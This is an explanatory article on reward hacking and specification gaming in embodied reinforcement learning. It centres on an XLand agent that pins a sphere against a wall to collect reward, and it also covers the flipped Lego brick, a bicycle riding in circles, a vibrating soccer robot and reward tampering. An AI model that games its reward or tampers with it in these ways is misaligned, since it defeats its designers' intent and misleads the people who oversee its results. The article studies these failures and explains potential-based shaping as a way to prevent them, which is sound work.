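# Reward hacking through physical exploits in embodied tasks: the case of the cornered sphere

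## How embodied agents are rewarded, and what reward hacking means

Stop Rolling is a task in XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world that the AI company DeepMind built to train and test agents. The agent earns reward whenever a sphere is not touching the floor at the bottom of a slope and the agent is not holding it. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) reported in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* that one agent threw the sphere up the slope, often cornered it between its own body and a wall, and then earned reward for the rest of the run without moving.

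Stooke and colleagues present this as an improvement on an earlier agent. But an agent that sits still and collects points might seem to be reward hacking, which roughly means scoring well while failing to do what the designer wanted. Whether it is doing so depends on how designers reward such agents and on what the term covers.

### A robot arm as an example

Reinforcement learning is the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a numerical score. The program is called the agent, and everything it acts on is called the environment. An embodied agent acts through a body, real or simulated, in a world with space, contact and gravity.

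Reacher is a standard task for simulated robots. An arm with two joints moves in a plane and should bring its fingertip to a randomly placed target quickly and keep it there. *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* (Vasan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the task in detail. Time is divided into equal timesteps. At each timestep the agent receives an observation, here the fingertip's position and velocity and the direction and distance to the target. It responds with an action, the torque to apply at each joint. The rule that turns observations into actions is called the policy. It is now usually a neural network, and it typically gives probabilities over the possible actions instead of one fixed choice.

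The simulator then computes where the arm moves, and a reward function turns the new situation into a number, called the reward. In one version of Reacher, the reward is 1 if the fingertip is inside the target and 0 otherwise. After 1000 timesteps the run, called an episode, ends and another begins.

What the agent learns to maximize is the return, the sum of the rewards over time. Designers often count later rewards for less, which they call discounting:

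G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here R₁ is the next reward, R₂ is the one after it, and γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0, only the next reward matters. If γ is 0.99, a reward that arrives at the hundredth timestep counts about 0.37 times as much as an immediate one, so an agent can gain by giving up some reward now to reach a good position later. Training adjusts the network so that actions that led to higher returns become more likely.

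In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook on reinforcement learning, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto treat a robot's motors, linkages and sensors as part of the environment because the agent cannot change them at will. They place the computation of the reward outside the agent for the same reason. Under this convention, a robot's arm or torso is another object in the environment, with a shape and a mass, and a policy can use it to block or wedge things as well as to carry them.

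### Reward on completion and reward at every timestep

A designer who wants the fingertip in the target can reward the agent when the fingertip arrives or for as long as it is there. The two rewards lead to different best plans.

A single reward of 1 on arrival, after which the episode ends, does not encourage an agent to be fast unless rewards are discounted. In an exercise by Sutton and Barto, a robot gets 1 for escaping a maze and 0 at all other times, and after learning for a while it shows no improvement. This is probably because every escape has a return of 1, whether it took ten steps or ten thousand. Discounting fixes this by making later escapes worth less, and so does a reward of −1 at every timestep until the robot gets out. Vasan and colleagues use the −1 version for their arm and end the episode when the fingertip reaches the target almost at rest. With either fix, the best plan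 is to get there fast, and nothing after the episode ends affects the return.

Now suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 at every timestep in which the fingertip is inside the target, and the episode always runs for 1000 timesteps. If γ is 0.99 and the arm arrives at the hundredth timestep and stays until the end, the return is about 37, a hundred times what a single reward on arrival would have given. If the arm drifts out after 50 timesteps and never comes back, the return is about 15.

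With any reward that can only be 0 or 1, an agent cannot make up for a missed reward by earning more than 1 at another timestep. Once the rewarded condition holds, the agent therefore gets the highest possible return from then on by keeping it true at every remaining timestep, and it loses the reward for each timestep at which the condition fails. An agent can also gain by first taking time to reach a position where the condition will keep holding. Without discounting, an agent that takes 300 of its 1000 timesteps to find a secure position and then keeps it earns 700, while one that meets the condition on alternate timesteps from the start earns 500.

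So the best plan under this kind of reward is to reach a good state and stay there. Staying there can require movement. Sutton and Barto describe a cart that earns 1 for each timestep in which a pole hinged to it has not fallen over, and the cart has to keep moving to hold the pole up. But if nothing disturbs the good state, or if the agent's body keeps it in place, doing nothing more is an optimal choice.

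Robotics researchers deliberately build tasks that reward an agent for staying at its goal as well as reaching it. In the Control Suite, the set of benchmark tasks described in *dm_control* (2020), nearly all rewards lie between 0 and 1 and come close to 1 near the goal, and every episode lasts 1000 timesteps. In the Farama Foundation's *Pick And Place*, a simulated robot has to move a block to a target that may be in mid-air and hold it there, because the episode does not end when the block arrives. In XLand, the reward is 1 at each timestep in which the agent's goal is satisfied and 0 otherwise, over 900 timesteps. Stooke and colleagues give the example of a player that earns reward for being near a purple sphere and only has to stand still if it starts next to the sphere.

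An agent that stands still and collects reward is therefore not necessarily cheating. That depends on whether the designer wanted the state the agent preserves.

Training may not find the plan that scores highest under the reward function, though. Vasan and colleagues trained 30 policies under each of three rewards: −1 per timestep until arrival, 1 per timestep inside the target, and the second reward with a penalty for distance from the target. The policies trained on −1 per timestep reached the target about three times as fast as the others on an easy version of Reacher and twice as fast on a hard one. They also stayed inside it longer, although the other policies were the ones rewarded for staying. A plausible reason is that these policies had to arrive almost at rest, which the others struggled to do. Whatever the reason, a policy's behaviour alone is weak evidence of what its reward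 function favoured.

### Reward hacking and specification gaming

Sutton and Barto warn that a reward should specify the agent's goal, not how to reach it. They point out that a chess program rewarded for taking pieces may learn to take pieces and still lose the game.

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) gave this kind of failure its usual name, reward hacking, in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They define it as what happens when the designer's objective admits an easy solution that "formally maximizes it but perverts the spirit of the designer's intent". Their running example is an imaginary office-cleaning robot, which might shut its eyes if it is rewarded for seeing no mess, or make more messes if it is rewarded for each one it cleans up. They distinguish reward hacking from negative side effects, as when the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest route to a mess. There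 the robot does clean the office, but it damages something that the objective left out. They also observe that, to the agent, a hack is part of how the environment works and as valid as any other strategy.

The companion term, specification gaming, comes from a DeepMind blog post of the same name. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define it as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". They include in the specification the reward formula, the choice of training environment and any extra rewards for partial progress. In one of their examples, a robot arm that was supposed to stack one Lego brick on another flipped the first brick over instead.

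Both definitions require the agent to score well on the formal measure and fail to achieve the intended outcome. An agent that scores well by a method nobody foresaw, and does what the designer wanted, has found a new solution. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which startled experts and helped the Go program AlphaGo win the game. They place such solutions and the flipped brick at opposite ends of a spectrum, and concede that they have no objective way to tell the two apart. In the sphere case, the agent clearly scored well, so whether the case meets the definitions depends on what the designers intended.

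Many researchers use the two terms interchangeably. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of first-hand accounts of surprising AI behaviour that Krakovna co-authored, does so too. Other researchers distinguish between the terms in ways that affect the sphere case.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, by Skalse, Howe and colleagues, gives a formal definition that compares two reward functions, the proxy that the agent optimizes and the true one that captures what people want. The proxy is hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the expected proxy return while lowering the expected true return, and unhackable otherwise. This definition is exact, but applying it requires a true reward function. Stooke and colleagues wrote only one reward function for Stop Rolling, and what else they may have wanted is a matter of interpretation.

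Definitions also differ on the role of training. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) notes that some people use "reward hacking" only for exploits that an agent learns during training, while others use it for any exploited evaluation, even after training has ended. The paper studies language models after training and calls what it measures specification gaming. The forum post *Confusion around the term reward hacking* defines the narrow sense as undesired behaviour that earns high reward under the reward function the model trained on. Under that definition, nobody can diagnose reward hacking from behaviour without knowing how the training went. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, applies the term to any cheating on a task, in a footnote quoted by a commenter on that post. It adds that models receive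 no reward for their scores in its tests, so the cheating is evidence of what they learned earlier.

Stop Rolling was a test task that Stooke and colleagues wrote by hand, one of a set that their training process would generate extremely rarely or never. XLand agents also do not observe their reward. In the broad sense, the sphere case is reward hacking if the agent scored well and defeated the purpose of the task. In the narrow sense, it is reward hacking only if similar behavior also earned reward while the agent was learning, against the designers' wishes.

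### Loopholes, simulator errors and tampering

People also use "reward hacking" for failures with quite different causes. Three of them matter here:

- A loophole in the wording of the reward: the physics is sound and the computer calculates the score correctly, but the formula also rewards outcomes that the designer did not want. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent circled a lagoon hitting the same reappearing targets and outscored human players by about 20 percent, without finishing the race.
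- An error in the simulated physics: the agent scores by doing something that no real body could do. In a hide-and-seek simulation that Dharna and colleagues describe, agents got rid of a ramp by pushing it into a corner at an angle that sent it through the wall.
- Interference with the reward signal, or reward tampering: the agent alters the process that produces its reward.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) divides reward tampering into two kinds. An agent can change the reward function itself, for instance by rewriting the program that computes it, or corrupt the information the function receives about the world. The cleaning robot that shuts its eyes seems to be an example of the second kind. Everitt and colleagues explicitly exclude gaming an intact reward function from reward tampering. Amodei and colleagues,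 by contrast, count tampering as one form of reward hacking, and Krakovna and colleagues discuss both tampering and simulator bugs under specification gaming.

The distinction matters in practice because, as Dharna and colleagues note, a flawed reward usually calls for a new reward, while a flawed environment calls for a bug fix or an added constraint. They admit that the boundary is fuzzy. In an early version of the hide-and-seek simulation, the playing area had no edges, and the hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it endlessly. The researchers changed both the environment, by enclosing the area, and the reward, by adding a penalty for leaving it. In the comments on the Alignment Forum copy of the DeepMind researchers' blog post, Krakovna instead treats capturing the task in a reward function as a design problem, and tampering and wrong assumptions about the environment as implementation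 problems, which would remain even if the design were perfect.

As far as the published account shows, the sphere case involved neither a simulator error nor tampering. A real ball can also stay up on a slope if it is wedged between a body and a wall. Stooke and colleagues report a physics bug in XLand, but in a different task, where an object appeared outside the area that players could reach. As for tampering, XLand computes reward from physical relations, such as which object is touching which floor, and the agent changed those relations only by throwing the sphere and standing in its way. If this was reward hacking, the fault lay in which states the designers chose to reward.

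## The sphere on the slope: the task, the reward and the two agents

Every reward in XLand depends on a short logical formula about which things touch, hold, see or lie near each other. The formula for Stop Rolling has two conditions, and Stooke and colleagues compare two agents that met them in very different ways.

### The simulated world

XLand runs on Unity, a video game engine that simulates how solid objects move, fall and collide. Four walls surround a rectangular area of flat floors and ramps. The area contains loose cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs, each coloured black, purple or yellow. Up to three players share a world. Each player's body is 1.65 metres tall and appears as an upright capsule in the pictures in *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), DeepMind's own summary of the work.

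At each timestep the agent receives a 72 by 96 pixel colour image from its body's point of view and a few readings, such as whether it is holding something. It also receives its goal, but not its reward, so it has to work out from the image whether it has met the goal. It can move, sidestep, turn, look up or down, grab an object and use a gadget, in any combination. It grabs objects with a beam, which can hold them at a distance from its body.

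Each player carries one of two gadgets. The freeze gadget fixes an object in place for 5 seconds. The tag gadget removes an object or another player from the world for 3 seconds, then returns it to where it started the episode.

An episode lasts 900 timesteps, or two minutes at normal speed (7.5 timesteps a second). Every episode in a given world starts from the same arrangement. An agent playing alone can still act differently from one episode to the next, because it samples its actions from a probability distribution.

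### How XLand expresses a goal

Stooke and colleagues build all their goals from four relations, each with an exact test:

- near(a, b) is true if the gap between two objects or players is at most 1 metre. To measure the gap, the program takes the point on each of them that is closest to the other's centre of mass and finds the midpoint between these two points. It then finds the point on each surface closest to that midpoint and measures the distance between them. This is quick to compute and takes the size of the objects into account.
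- see(a, b) is true for a player a if b appears in its field of view. If a is an object, the relation is true when nothing blocks a straight line between the two centres of mass.
- on(a, b) is true if the object or player a is in contact with the upper surface of a floor of colour b.
- hold(a, b) is true if player a has object b in its beam.

A relation applied to particular things is a predicate, a statement that is true or false at each timestep. A designer can put "not" in front of any predicate, join several with "and" to make what Stooke and colleagues call an option, and join several options with "or". One of their examples has two options: hold a purple sphere while near a yellow sphere, or be near a yellow sphere while seeing an opponent who is not holding it. If true counts as 1 and false as 0, the reward at each timestep is:

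reward = the maximum, over all options, of the minimum over the predicates in that option

An option's minimum is 1 only if all its predicates are true, and the maximum is 1 if at least one option is fully true. Satisfying two options at once gives no more reward than satisfying one.

None of the four relations refers to speed, force or time, so the designers could not directly ask for a sphere to stop rolling or stay where it was. They could instead specify which arrangements of things would earn reward, and leave the agent to reach one and keep it.

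### The formula for Stop Rolling

The world for this task is one big slope, with a purple sphere at the top and a red floor at the bottom. Stooke and colleagues describe the goal in words. In their notation it would be:

not on(purple sphere, red floor) and not hold(me, purple sphere)

(Their appendix lists 212 predicates, none of which mentions a red floor, although several of their task descriptions do. The floor may have gone by another name in the program.)

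The first condition rules out one location for the sphere, and the second rules out picking it up and carrying it, which would be the easiest way to keep it out of that location. Everything else earns reward, so the sphere can lie on the slope, roll down it, fly through the air or balance on the agent's head. The agent can also pin the sphere with its body, since "hold" refers only to the beam.

Stooke and colleagues estimate how hard it is to find any reward in a game by counting combinations of true and false predicates. This task has two predicates, and the agent is rewarded in only one of their four combinations, when the sphere is neither on the red floor nor in the beam. Almost every position in the world earns the reward, so it is physically common even though the count makes it look fairly rare. The task is hard because gravity brings a loose sphere back to the red floor from nearly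 all of these positions, so the agent has to find one of the few where the sphere will stay, or else keep moving it off the red floor.

There are three versions of the task:

- In the first, the agent carries the freeze gadget.
- In the second, it carries the tag gadget.
- In the third, it carries the tag gadget and the slope is less steep.

Stooke and colleagues put a tick beside each version in their list of all 42 hand-written test tasks, to show that the agent earned reward at least once. The tick is very weak evidence of skill, because an agent that did nothing would also get one. The sphere starts at the top of the slope, where it is neither on the red floor nor in the agent's beam, so the goal should already be satisfied when the episode begins, and an inactive agent would earn reward until the sphere reached the bottom.

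### What the two agents did

DeepMind trained its agents in five generations, each of which started by learning from the best agent of the previous generation. Stooke and colleagues compared the final agents of generations 4 and 5 on several of the hand-written test tasks.

In Stop Rolling, the generation 4 agent lifted the sphere into the air and let it drop. The reward was 0 while the sphere was in the beam, because the second condition failed, and 1 between the release and the landing, when both conditions held. It returned to 0 once the sphere was back on the red floor.

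The generation 5 agent was the one that cornered the sphere. After throwing the sphere up the slope, the agent tried to block the way down with its body. This often pinned the sphere against a wall on the slope, where both conditions held for the rest of the episode.

The wall probably matters because the agent's body is rounded. In the open, a ball resting against the uphill side of the body will roll past after a slight push to either side, so the agent would have to make constant small corrections while seeing only a coarse image. If the agent stands so close to a wall that the ball cannot fit through the gap, gravity presses the ball into the notch between the body and the wall, and the agent does not need to correct its position.

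The evidence for all this is thin. The passage on Stop Rolling is five sentences long and gives no scores. "Often" could mean most episodes or a memorable minority, and Stooke and colleagues do not say how many they watched or which version of the task was used. The final agent averaged 585 out of 900 over the whole set of hand-written tasks, but that set runs from hide and seek to building ramps, so we can infer little from the average about how it did on this one. Each generation is also represented by a single trained network, so another agent from generation 4 might have behaved differently.

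The reward lasted at most for the rest of a two-minute episode, and nobody has reported what would happen if the agent had to hold the sphere there for an hour.

The results video that Stooke and colleagues released with the paper has a 70-second segment on the task, labelled "Stop Roll" (9:33 to 10:43), which is too short to show a whole episode at normal speed. According to its description, the video uses the same agent throughout, so it cannot show how the generation 4 agent compares. A clip like this can show that a behaviour happened, but not how often the agent succeeded.

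It is also unclear how deliberate any of it was. DeepMind writes that it is "difficult to pinpoint intentionality" in the agents' behaviour in general, and that the behaviour often looks accidental but happens consistently. Words like "tries to block" describe how the movements looked to the researchers.

### How much each plan earns

The rough calculation below illustrates how much the two plans differ. It assumes ordinary gravity, and the heights, distances and handling times are guesses.

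Suppose the generation 4 agent drops the sphere from 1.5 metres. The fall takes √(2 × 1.5 / 9.8), or about 0.55 seconds, which is about 4 timesteps. If the agent needs 3 seconds to lift and drop the sphere once, it completes 40 rounds in an episode and earns about 166 out of 900. An agent that has cornered the sphere by timestep 150 (20 seconds) earns 750, even if it earned nothing before that. Without discounting, cornering would still be the better plan even if it took until timestep 734.

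But Stooke and colleagues did discount rewards in training, with γ = 0.99, and this changes the comparison a good deal. At that rate, a reward of 1 at every timestep of a long episode adds up to about 100. Lifting and dropping earns an average of 0.184 per timestep, so its discounted return is about 18. Cornering the sphere at timestep T and keeping it there has a discounted return of about 100 × 0.99ᵀ. The two are equal when

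0.99ᵀ = 0.184, which gives T ≈ 168

If the agent earns nothing while it is setting up, cornering beats immediate lifting and dropping only if the agent manages it within about 168 timesteps, or 22 seconds. Cornering the sphere at timestep 150 earns only slightly more, 22 against 18. The limit also depends on the guesses. If the agent could lift and drop the sphere every 2 seconds, it would need to corner the sphere within about 128 timesteps for cornering to be the better plan.

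Reliability also matters. Suppose cornering takes 100 timesteps when it works, and a failed attempt earns nothing for the whole episode. Cornering then has to work about half the time to match lifting and dropping. For a clumsy agent, the generation 4 agent's behaviour could be the better choice under the training objective, even though it looks much worse to someone watching.

Throwing the sphere up the slope also earns reward, so the assumption that the agent earns nothing while setting up is too pessimistic. A solid ball on a 20-degree slope accelerates downhill at about 2.4 metres per second squared. If the agent throws the sphere so that it rolls 3 metres up, the sphere takes about 3.2 seconds to go up and come back, which gives 24 rewarded timesteps, compared with 4 for a drop. The table adds two plans that include throwing, with the same handling time between throws as between drops.

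| Plan | Rewarded timesteps out of 900 | Discounted return (γ = 0.99) |
|---|---|---|
| Lift and drop throughout | 166 | 18 |
| Corner at timestep 150, nothing earned before | 750 | 22 |
| Throw 3 metres up the slope, let it roll back, repeat | about 510 | 56 |
| Throw as above, then corner at timestep 150 | about 830 | 66 |

On these numbers, most of the discounted gain over the generation 4 agent comes from throwing the sphere instead of dropping it. Cornering adds less, but the agent risks little by trying it, since it keeps the reward for the throw even if the block fails. Without discounting, cornering adds much more, because it also secures the reward from the later part of the episode.

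These figures compare plans, but they do not explain how the agent came to behave as it did, because neither agent ever received reward for this task during training.

### What the gadgets could have earned

The three versions of the task give the agent a gadget, and the agent could earn more reward by using either gadget than by dropping the sphere. Stooke and colleagues do not mention the agent using one in Stop Rolling.

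Freezing the sphere holds it still for 5 seconds, or about 37 timesteps. If the agent freezes it away from the beam and the red floor, it stays out of the beam and off the floor for that time. An agent that lifted the sphere, let go and froze it in mid-air would earn about 42 timesteps of reward per round instead of 4, and around 620 in an episode. If the gadget needs no time to recharge, the agent could earn almost the full 900 by freezing the sphere near the top of the slope and freezing it again whenever it came loose.

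The generation 5 agent could use the gadget this way. In another test, it had to reach a pyramid on a higher floor with no ramp up to it. It threw objects around until a slab landed with one end on the upper floor, froze the slab and walked up it. It is a little surprising, then, that the account of Stop Rolling involves only the agent's body, unless the researchers were describing one of the versions with the tag gadget.

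The agent could also use the tag gadget. A tagged sphere disappears for 3 seconds and then returns to its starting place, which in this task is the top of the slope. On a plain reading of the formula, the agent would earn reward while the sphere is gone, because the sphere isn't touching any floor and nobody is holding it.

Stooke and colleagues do not state how the program evaluates a predicate about a missing object, but other tasks in the set suggest that this reading is right. In Tag Fiesta, each player carries a tag gadget and earns reward when another player is not touching any floor. The obvious way to earn it is to tag the other player out of the world, and the task would make little sense if the program counted a missing player as still touching the floor.

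If the same rule applies to objects, an agent could tag the sphere, wait for it to reappear, let it roll most of the way down and tag it again. It would earn reward at every timestep as long as it never missed. If the agent earned nothing while the sphere was missing, it would still earn reward during each trip down the slope. A trip takes about 2.9 seconds on a 10-metre slope at 20 degrees, so the agent would earn roughly half of the available reward.

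Under the tag version, the highest-scoring plan may be to keep making the sphere vanish, but cornering it earns nearly as much. Cornering at least leaves the sphere on the slope, where anyone can see that it is not rolling.

### Rebuilding the test

Rerunning the task would easily answer most of the open questions about the case, such as how often the agent succeeded and whether it would still corner the sphere on a different slope. Researchers outside DeepMind have not been able to do this. Brennan, Williams and colleagues pointed out in *Using Unity to Help Solve Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that neither XLand nor its successor, XLand 2.0, was open source, so other researchers could not build on the work or check the results.

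They responded by writing an open version of XLand, called OpenXLand. Like XLand, it runs on Unity and assembles worlds from floor pieces and ramps. The agent sees through a first-person camera and can move, turn and pick up objects. Rewards work as they do in XLand, but the user sets how many timesteps a run lasts. OpenXLand comes with six million ready-made worlds and six million ready-made sets of rules, and users can also build their own. A rule can make objects appear or disappear when a condition is met, a feature taken from XLand 2.0.

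Stop Rolling would need a ramp with a floor at the bottom, a sphere that rolls, a test for contact with that floor and a test for holding. Brennan and colleagues let users add their own conditions, so anyone could write either test if it was missing. The first release had no condition for seeing, but Stop Rolling does not use one.

A more important gap is that OpenXLand, at its release, had no way to give the agent the rules in force. An agent trained only on Stop Rolling would not need them, because its goal would never change. But DeepMind's agents had learned to read a goal and act on it, and they first met this one in the test. Repeating that experiment would require a way to give the agent its goal, and training on a huge variety of other goals. Brennan and colleagues note that DeepMind used over 50,000 hours of processor time on AI chips to train its agent for XLand 2.0.

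A smaller experiment would still be useful. Researchers could train agents on the Stop Rolling reward alone, vary the discounting, and count how many end up cornering the sphere. With γ = 0.9 and the earlier illustrative figures, an agent would have to corner the sphere within two to four seconds to beat lifting and dropping it. If discounting largely determines which plan an agent settles on, most agents trained with γ = 0.9 should stick to drops and short throws, and cornering should become common only as γ approaches 1.

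## The view that the reward failed to say what was wanted

On the simplest reading of the sphere case, the agent did what the formula rewarded, so any fault lies in the formula. The formula for Stop Rolling rules out only the red floor and the agent's beam. It has no condition on whether the sphere is moving or what the agent does with its body, so if the designers cared about either, they failed to specify it.

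Krakovna and colleagues defend this reading for specification gaming in general. They trace the gaming to a mistake in describing the task, "rather than any flaw in the RL algorithm". They add that gaming is a good sign for people who build learning algorithms, because it means the algorithm has found a new way to meet its objective.

Good evidence for this view would be a case where researchers kept the same learning algorithm, corrected the specification and got the behaviour they wanted. The robot arm that flipped a Lego brick is close to such a case.

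### How trial and error reaches an exploit

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated arm with three fingers to pick up a Duplo brick and stack it on another. Each episode lasted 150 timesteps, or 7.5 seconds. When they rewarded the arm only for stacked bricks, it learned nothing, because random movements almost never stack two bricks. They therefore added rewards for partial progress, a practice called reward shaping. In one version, the arm earned the following at each timestep:

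- 0.125 if the point between its fingertips was in a box around the first brick
- 0.25 if the first brick was at least 3 centimetres above the table
- 1 if the bricks were stacked

Popov and colleagues write that the brick can reach 3 centimetres only if the arm is holding it. Whether that is true depends on which point of the brick the program uses to measure height. At one stage the program used the wrong point, which Krakovna and colleagues identify as the bottom face. The arm could raise the bottom face by turning the brick over, without picking it up.

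The paper mentions the flip in half a sentence, so the account below is a reconstruction from the published learning algorithm.

The algorithm adds random noise to every action, so even an untrained arm moves about and sometimes hits the brick by accident. The reward for reaching soon keeps the fingers close to the brick, which makes hits more common, and some hits tip the brick over. A proper lift is much rarer, because the fingers have to close on opposite sides of the brick and stay closed while the arm rises.

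When a push tips the brick far enough, the program records a reward of 0.25, twice what the arm gets for being near the brick. It stores this timestep in a memory that it draws on for training updates. Popov and colleagues ran up to 40 updates for every new timestep, so one lucky push could affect training many times.

The updates involve two neural networks. One is the policy, and the other, called the critic, estimates the return that will follow a given action in a given situation. For each stored timestep, the program moves the critic's estimate towards

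reward received + γ × estimated return from the next situation

Suppose γ is 0.99 and the push earns a single reward of 0.25. The estimate for the push then moves towards 0.25, the estimate for the movement just before it towards 0.248, and the one before that towards 0.245, so the approach to the brick gets credit as well as the push. The program adjusts the policy towards actions with higher estimates, and the arm pushes the brick more often.

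The noise continues to vary the pushes. Those that tip the brick sooner or more reliably bring a higher return, so further updates shift the policy towards them. After enough repetitions, the policy consistently produces a movement that first happened by accident.

At this point the reward gives the arm little incentive to learn a proper grasp. The height reward is a flat 0.25, so raising the brick further adds nothing. Stacking would earn four times as much per timestep, but the arm would first have to turn the brick back over, grip it, carry it and line it up, and it could lose the 0.25 along the way. Most small changes to the policy therefore lower the return or leave it the same.

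This also means that the flip was probably not the highest-scoring plan. If the faulty version gave a reward of 1 for stacked bricks, as all the published versions did, an arm that stacked them by timestep 50 and left them alone would have received at least 100. An arm that somehow collected 0.25 at every timestep would have received 37.5. The mistake in the formula explains why flipping the brick was rewarded at all, but to explain why the arm settled on flipping, we also need to know how it learned.

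Popov and colleagues report another failure that shows this even more clearly. An agent picked up the brick correctly but did not stack it, because it would have lost the grasping reward before receiving the stacking reward. Suppose the gap lasted 10 timesteps and 50 timesteps remained after it. By stacking, the agent would have given up 2.5 in reward during the gap and then received 50, whereas holding the brick for all 60 timesteps would have brought 15. Stacking offered much more reward under the formula, but the agent had to go through a period of lower reward to discover this.

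Still, changes to the specification solved the problem. The same algorithm learned the whole task when given additional rewards that rose smoothly as the brick approached its place on the stack. Popov and colleagues also managed without intermediate rewards by starting each training episode at a random point along a successful run. The arm was then often close to finishing, and the plain reward for stacked bricks was enough. Their trained policies stacked the bricks from 95.5% of 1000 random starting positions.

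Krakovna and colleagues suggest that a fuller description of the stacked brick would require its top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the other brick. They warn that it is easy to forget one of these conditions. People picture a stacked brick the right way up, so they may not think to write that down.

### A bicycle, a soccer robot and a walking robot

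In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) wanted an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, the agent was rewarded for riding towards the goal but was not penalised for riding away from it. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

The formula explains the circling well. If the goal is far away, an agent riding in a circle with a radius of 30 metres gets about 60 metres closer to it during half of each lap and about 60 metres further away during the other half. It receives a reward for getting closer and no penalty for moving away, so every lap adds to its total reward. Riding straight to the goal would earn the reward for approaching only once.

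Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, retell a similar story about a robot learning to play soccer. Its designers added a small reward for touching the ball, since a team needs possession to score. The robot learned to stay beside the ball and vibrate, touching it as often as possible. According to lecture slides from Brown University (2024), rewards for touching the ball can add up to more than the reward for scoring. If, hypothetically, a goal earned 1 point and a touch earned 0.01, a robot that touched the ball twice a second would earn the equivalent of a goal every 50 seconds.

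The robot presumably vibrated because each new contact earned a reward. If the reward had been for every timestep in contact with the ball, as XLand's rewards would be, the robot could have leaned on the ball and kept still. The vibrating robot and the motionless agent beside the sphere may have behaved differently because the robot was rewarded for an event, which encourages an agent to repeat it, and the other agent was rewarded for a state, which encourages an agent to stay in it.

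*Evolving Stable Strategies* (Ha, 2017) describes a case physically closer to the sphere. A simulated Minitaur, a four-legged robot, had to walk forward with a toy duck on its back, and the run failed if the duck fell off. Ha hoped that carrying something would force the robot to learn a steadier walk. The duck had a flat bottom and was fairly easy to carry, so Ha replaced it with a ball. The robot let the ball slide into a hole in its body meant for its legs, and walked across the floor with it there.

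Ha does not give the reward formula, but the behaviour makes sense if the robot earned reward for walking forward and the run continued as long as the ball stayed off the ground. Neither condition required the robot to balance the ball, and a ball in a hole is easier to carry than one on a flat back.

Ha's search method was also quite different from the one that trained the Lego arm. An evolution strategy tries many sets of numbers for the policy network, runs a whole episode with each, and moves towards the sets with the highest total reward, without tracing that reward to individual actions. Both methods led to exploits despite this difference, which is some evidence that the exploits come from the task rather than a quirk of one algorithm.

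Ha blamed flaws in the design of the environment and left the reward unchanged. With a smaller ball, the search found a policy that balanced the ball while walking and could also carry the duck. The view that the reward failed to specify what was wanted therefore needs to be a little broader here. The same formula encouraged balancing with the smaller ball and wedging with the larger one, and a designer could have spotted the problem only by considering the formula together with the shape of the robot.

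### Shaping that makes loops worthless

The bicycle and the soccer robot went wrong because of rewards their designers had added as hints. Ng and colleagues found a way to add hints that cannot change which policies are best.

The designer first gives every situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for situations that seem closer to success. When the agent moves from s to the next situation s′, it receives an extra reward:

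F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent therefore receives a bonus when it makes progress and loses it again when that progress is undone. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* contrasts this with direct shaping, in which the agent receives Φ itself at every timestep and so keeps collecting reward for staying in a good situation.

To see why loops earn nothing, add up the extra rewards over an episode that passes through the situations s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to sₙ:

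[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) that comes from the second. The same happens with γ²Φ(s₂), and so on down the line. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. Only the two ends remain:

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

Without discounting (γ = 1), a loop that ends where it began adds exactly Φ(s₀) − Φ(s₀) = 0. With discounting, a single loop can shift the sum slightly. But if the episode is long, or if the designer sets the potential of the final situation to 0, the final situation's term disappears and the total over the whole run is −Φ(s₀). The agent cannot change this total because it depends only on where the episode started.

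Klassen (2016) works through a small example without discounting in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the 1999 paper. A bicycle moves along a row of four positions. Each move loses 1 point, and the final step to the goal earns 100. Suppose the designer adds 3 points for every move to the right. Moving right then earns 2 points and moving left still loses 1, so going right and back earns 1. The bicycle earns 106 points by riding straight to the goal, but it can always earn 1 more by going back and forth again before finishing.

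Now suppose the four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. A move to the right still earns 2, but a move to the left loses 4. Moving right and then back loses 2 in total, the same as before the designer added anything.

The same method would have worked for the other cases. If the soccer robot's potential is 1 while it touches the ball and 0 otherwise, it gains 1 when it makes contact and loses about 1 when it breaks contact, so vibrating is pointless. The height of the brick could also be a potential in the Lego arm's reward. Even if the program measured height from the wrong face, flipping the brick would bring a single bonus that cancels out over the episode, instead of a reward at every step.

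As Klassen notes, potential-based shaping shifts the return of every policy from a given starting situation by the same amount, so it also preserves the order of policies that are good but not the best. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also shows that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other kind of added reward may change which policy is best, except for simple rescaling, such as doubling every reward. Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, an agent with this kind of shaping makes the same updates as an agent without it whose initial estimates already include the potential. A potential is thus like a first guess about how promising each situation is, which experience can later correct.

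But potential-based shaping preserves the best policies of whatever reward the designer started with, even if that reward is wrong. In Stop Rolling, the reward of 0 or 1 is the goal itself, and there is no added hint to fix. Adding a potential would not change how attractive cornering, freezing and tagging are relative to each other. The designers would still have to write the basic reward correctly, because with a potential alone, every policy would have the same return and the agent would have no goal.

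### How strict a safe reward has to be

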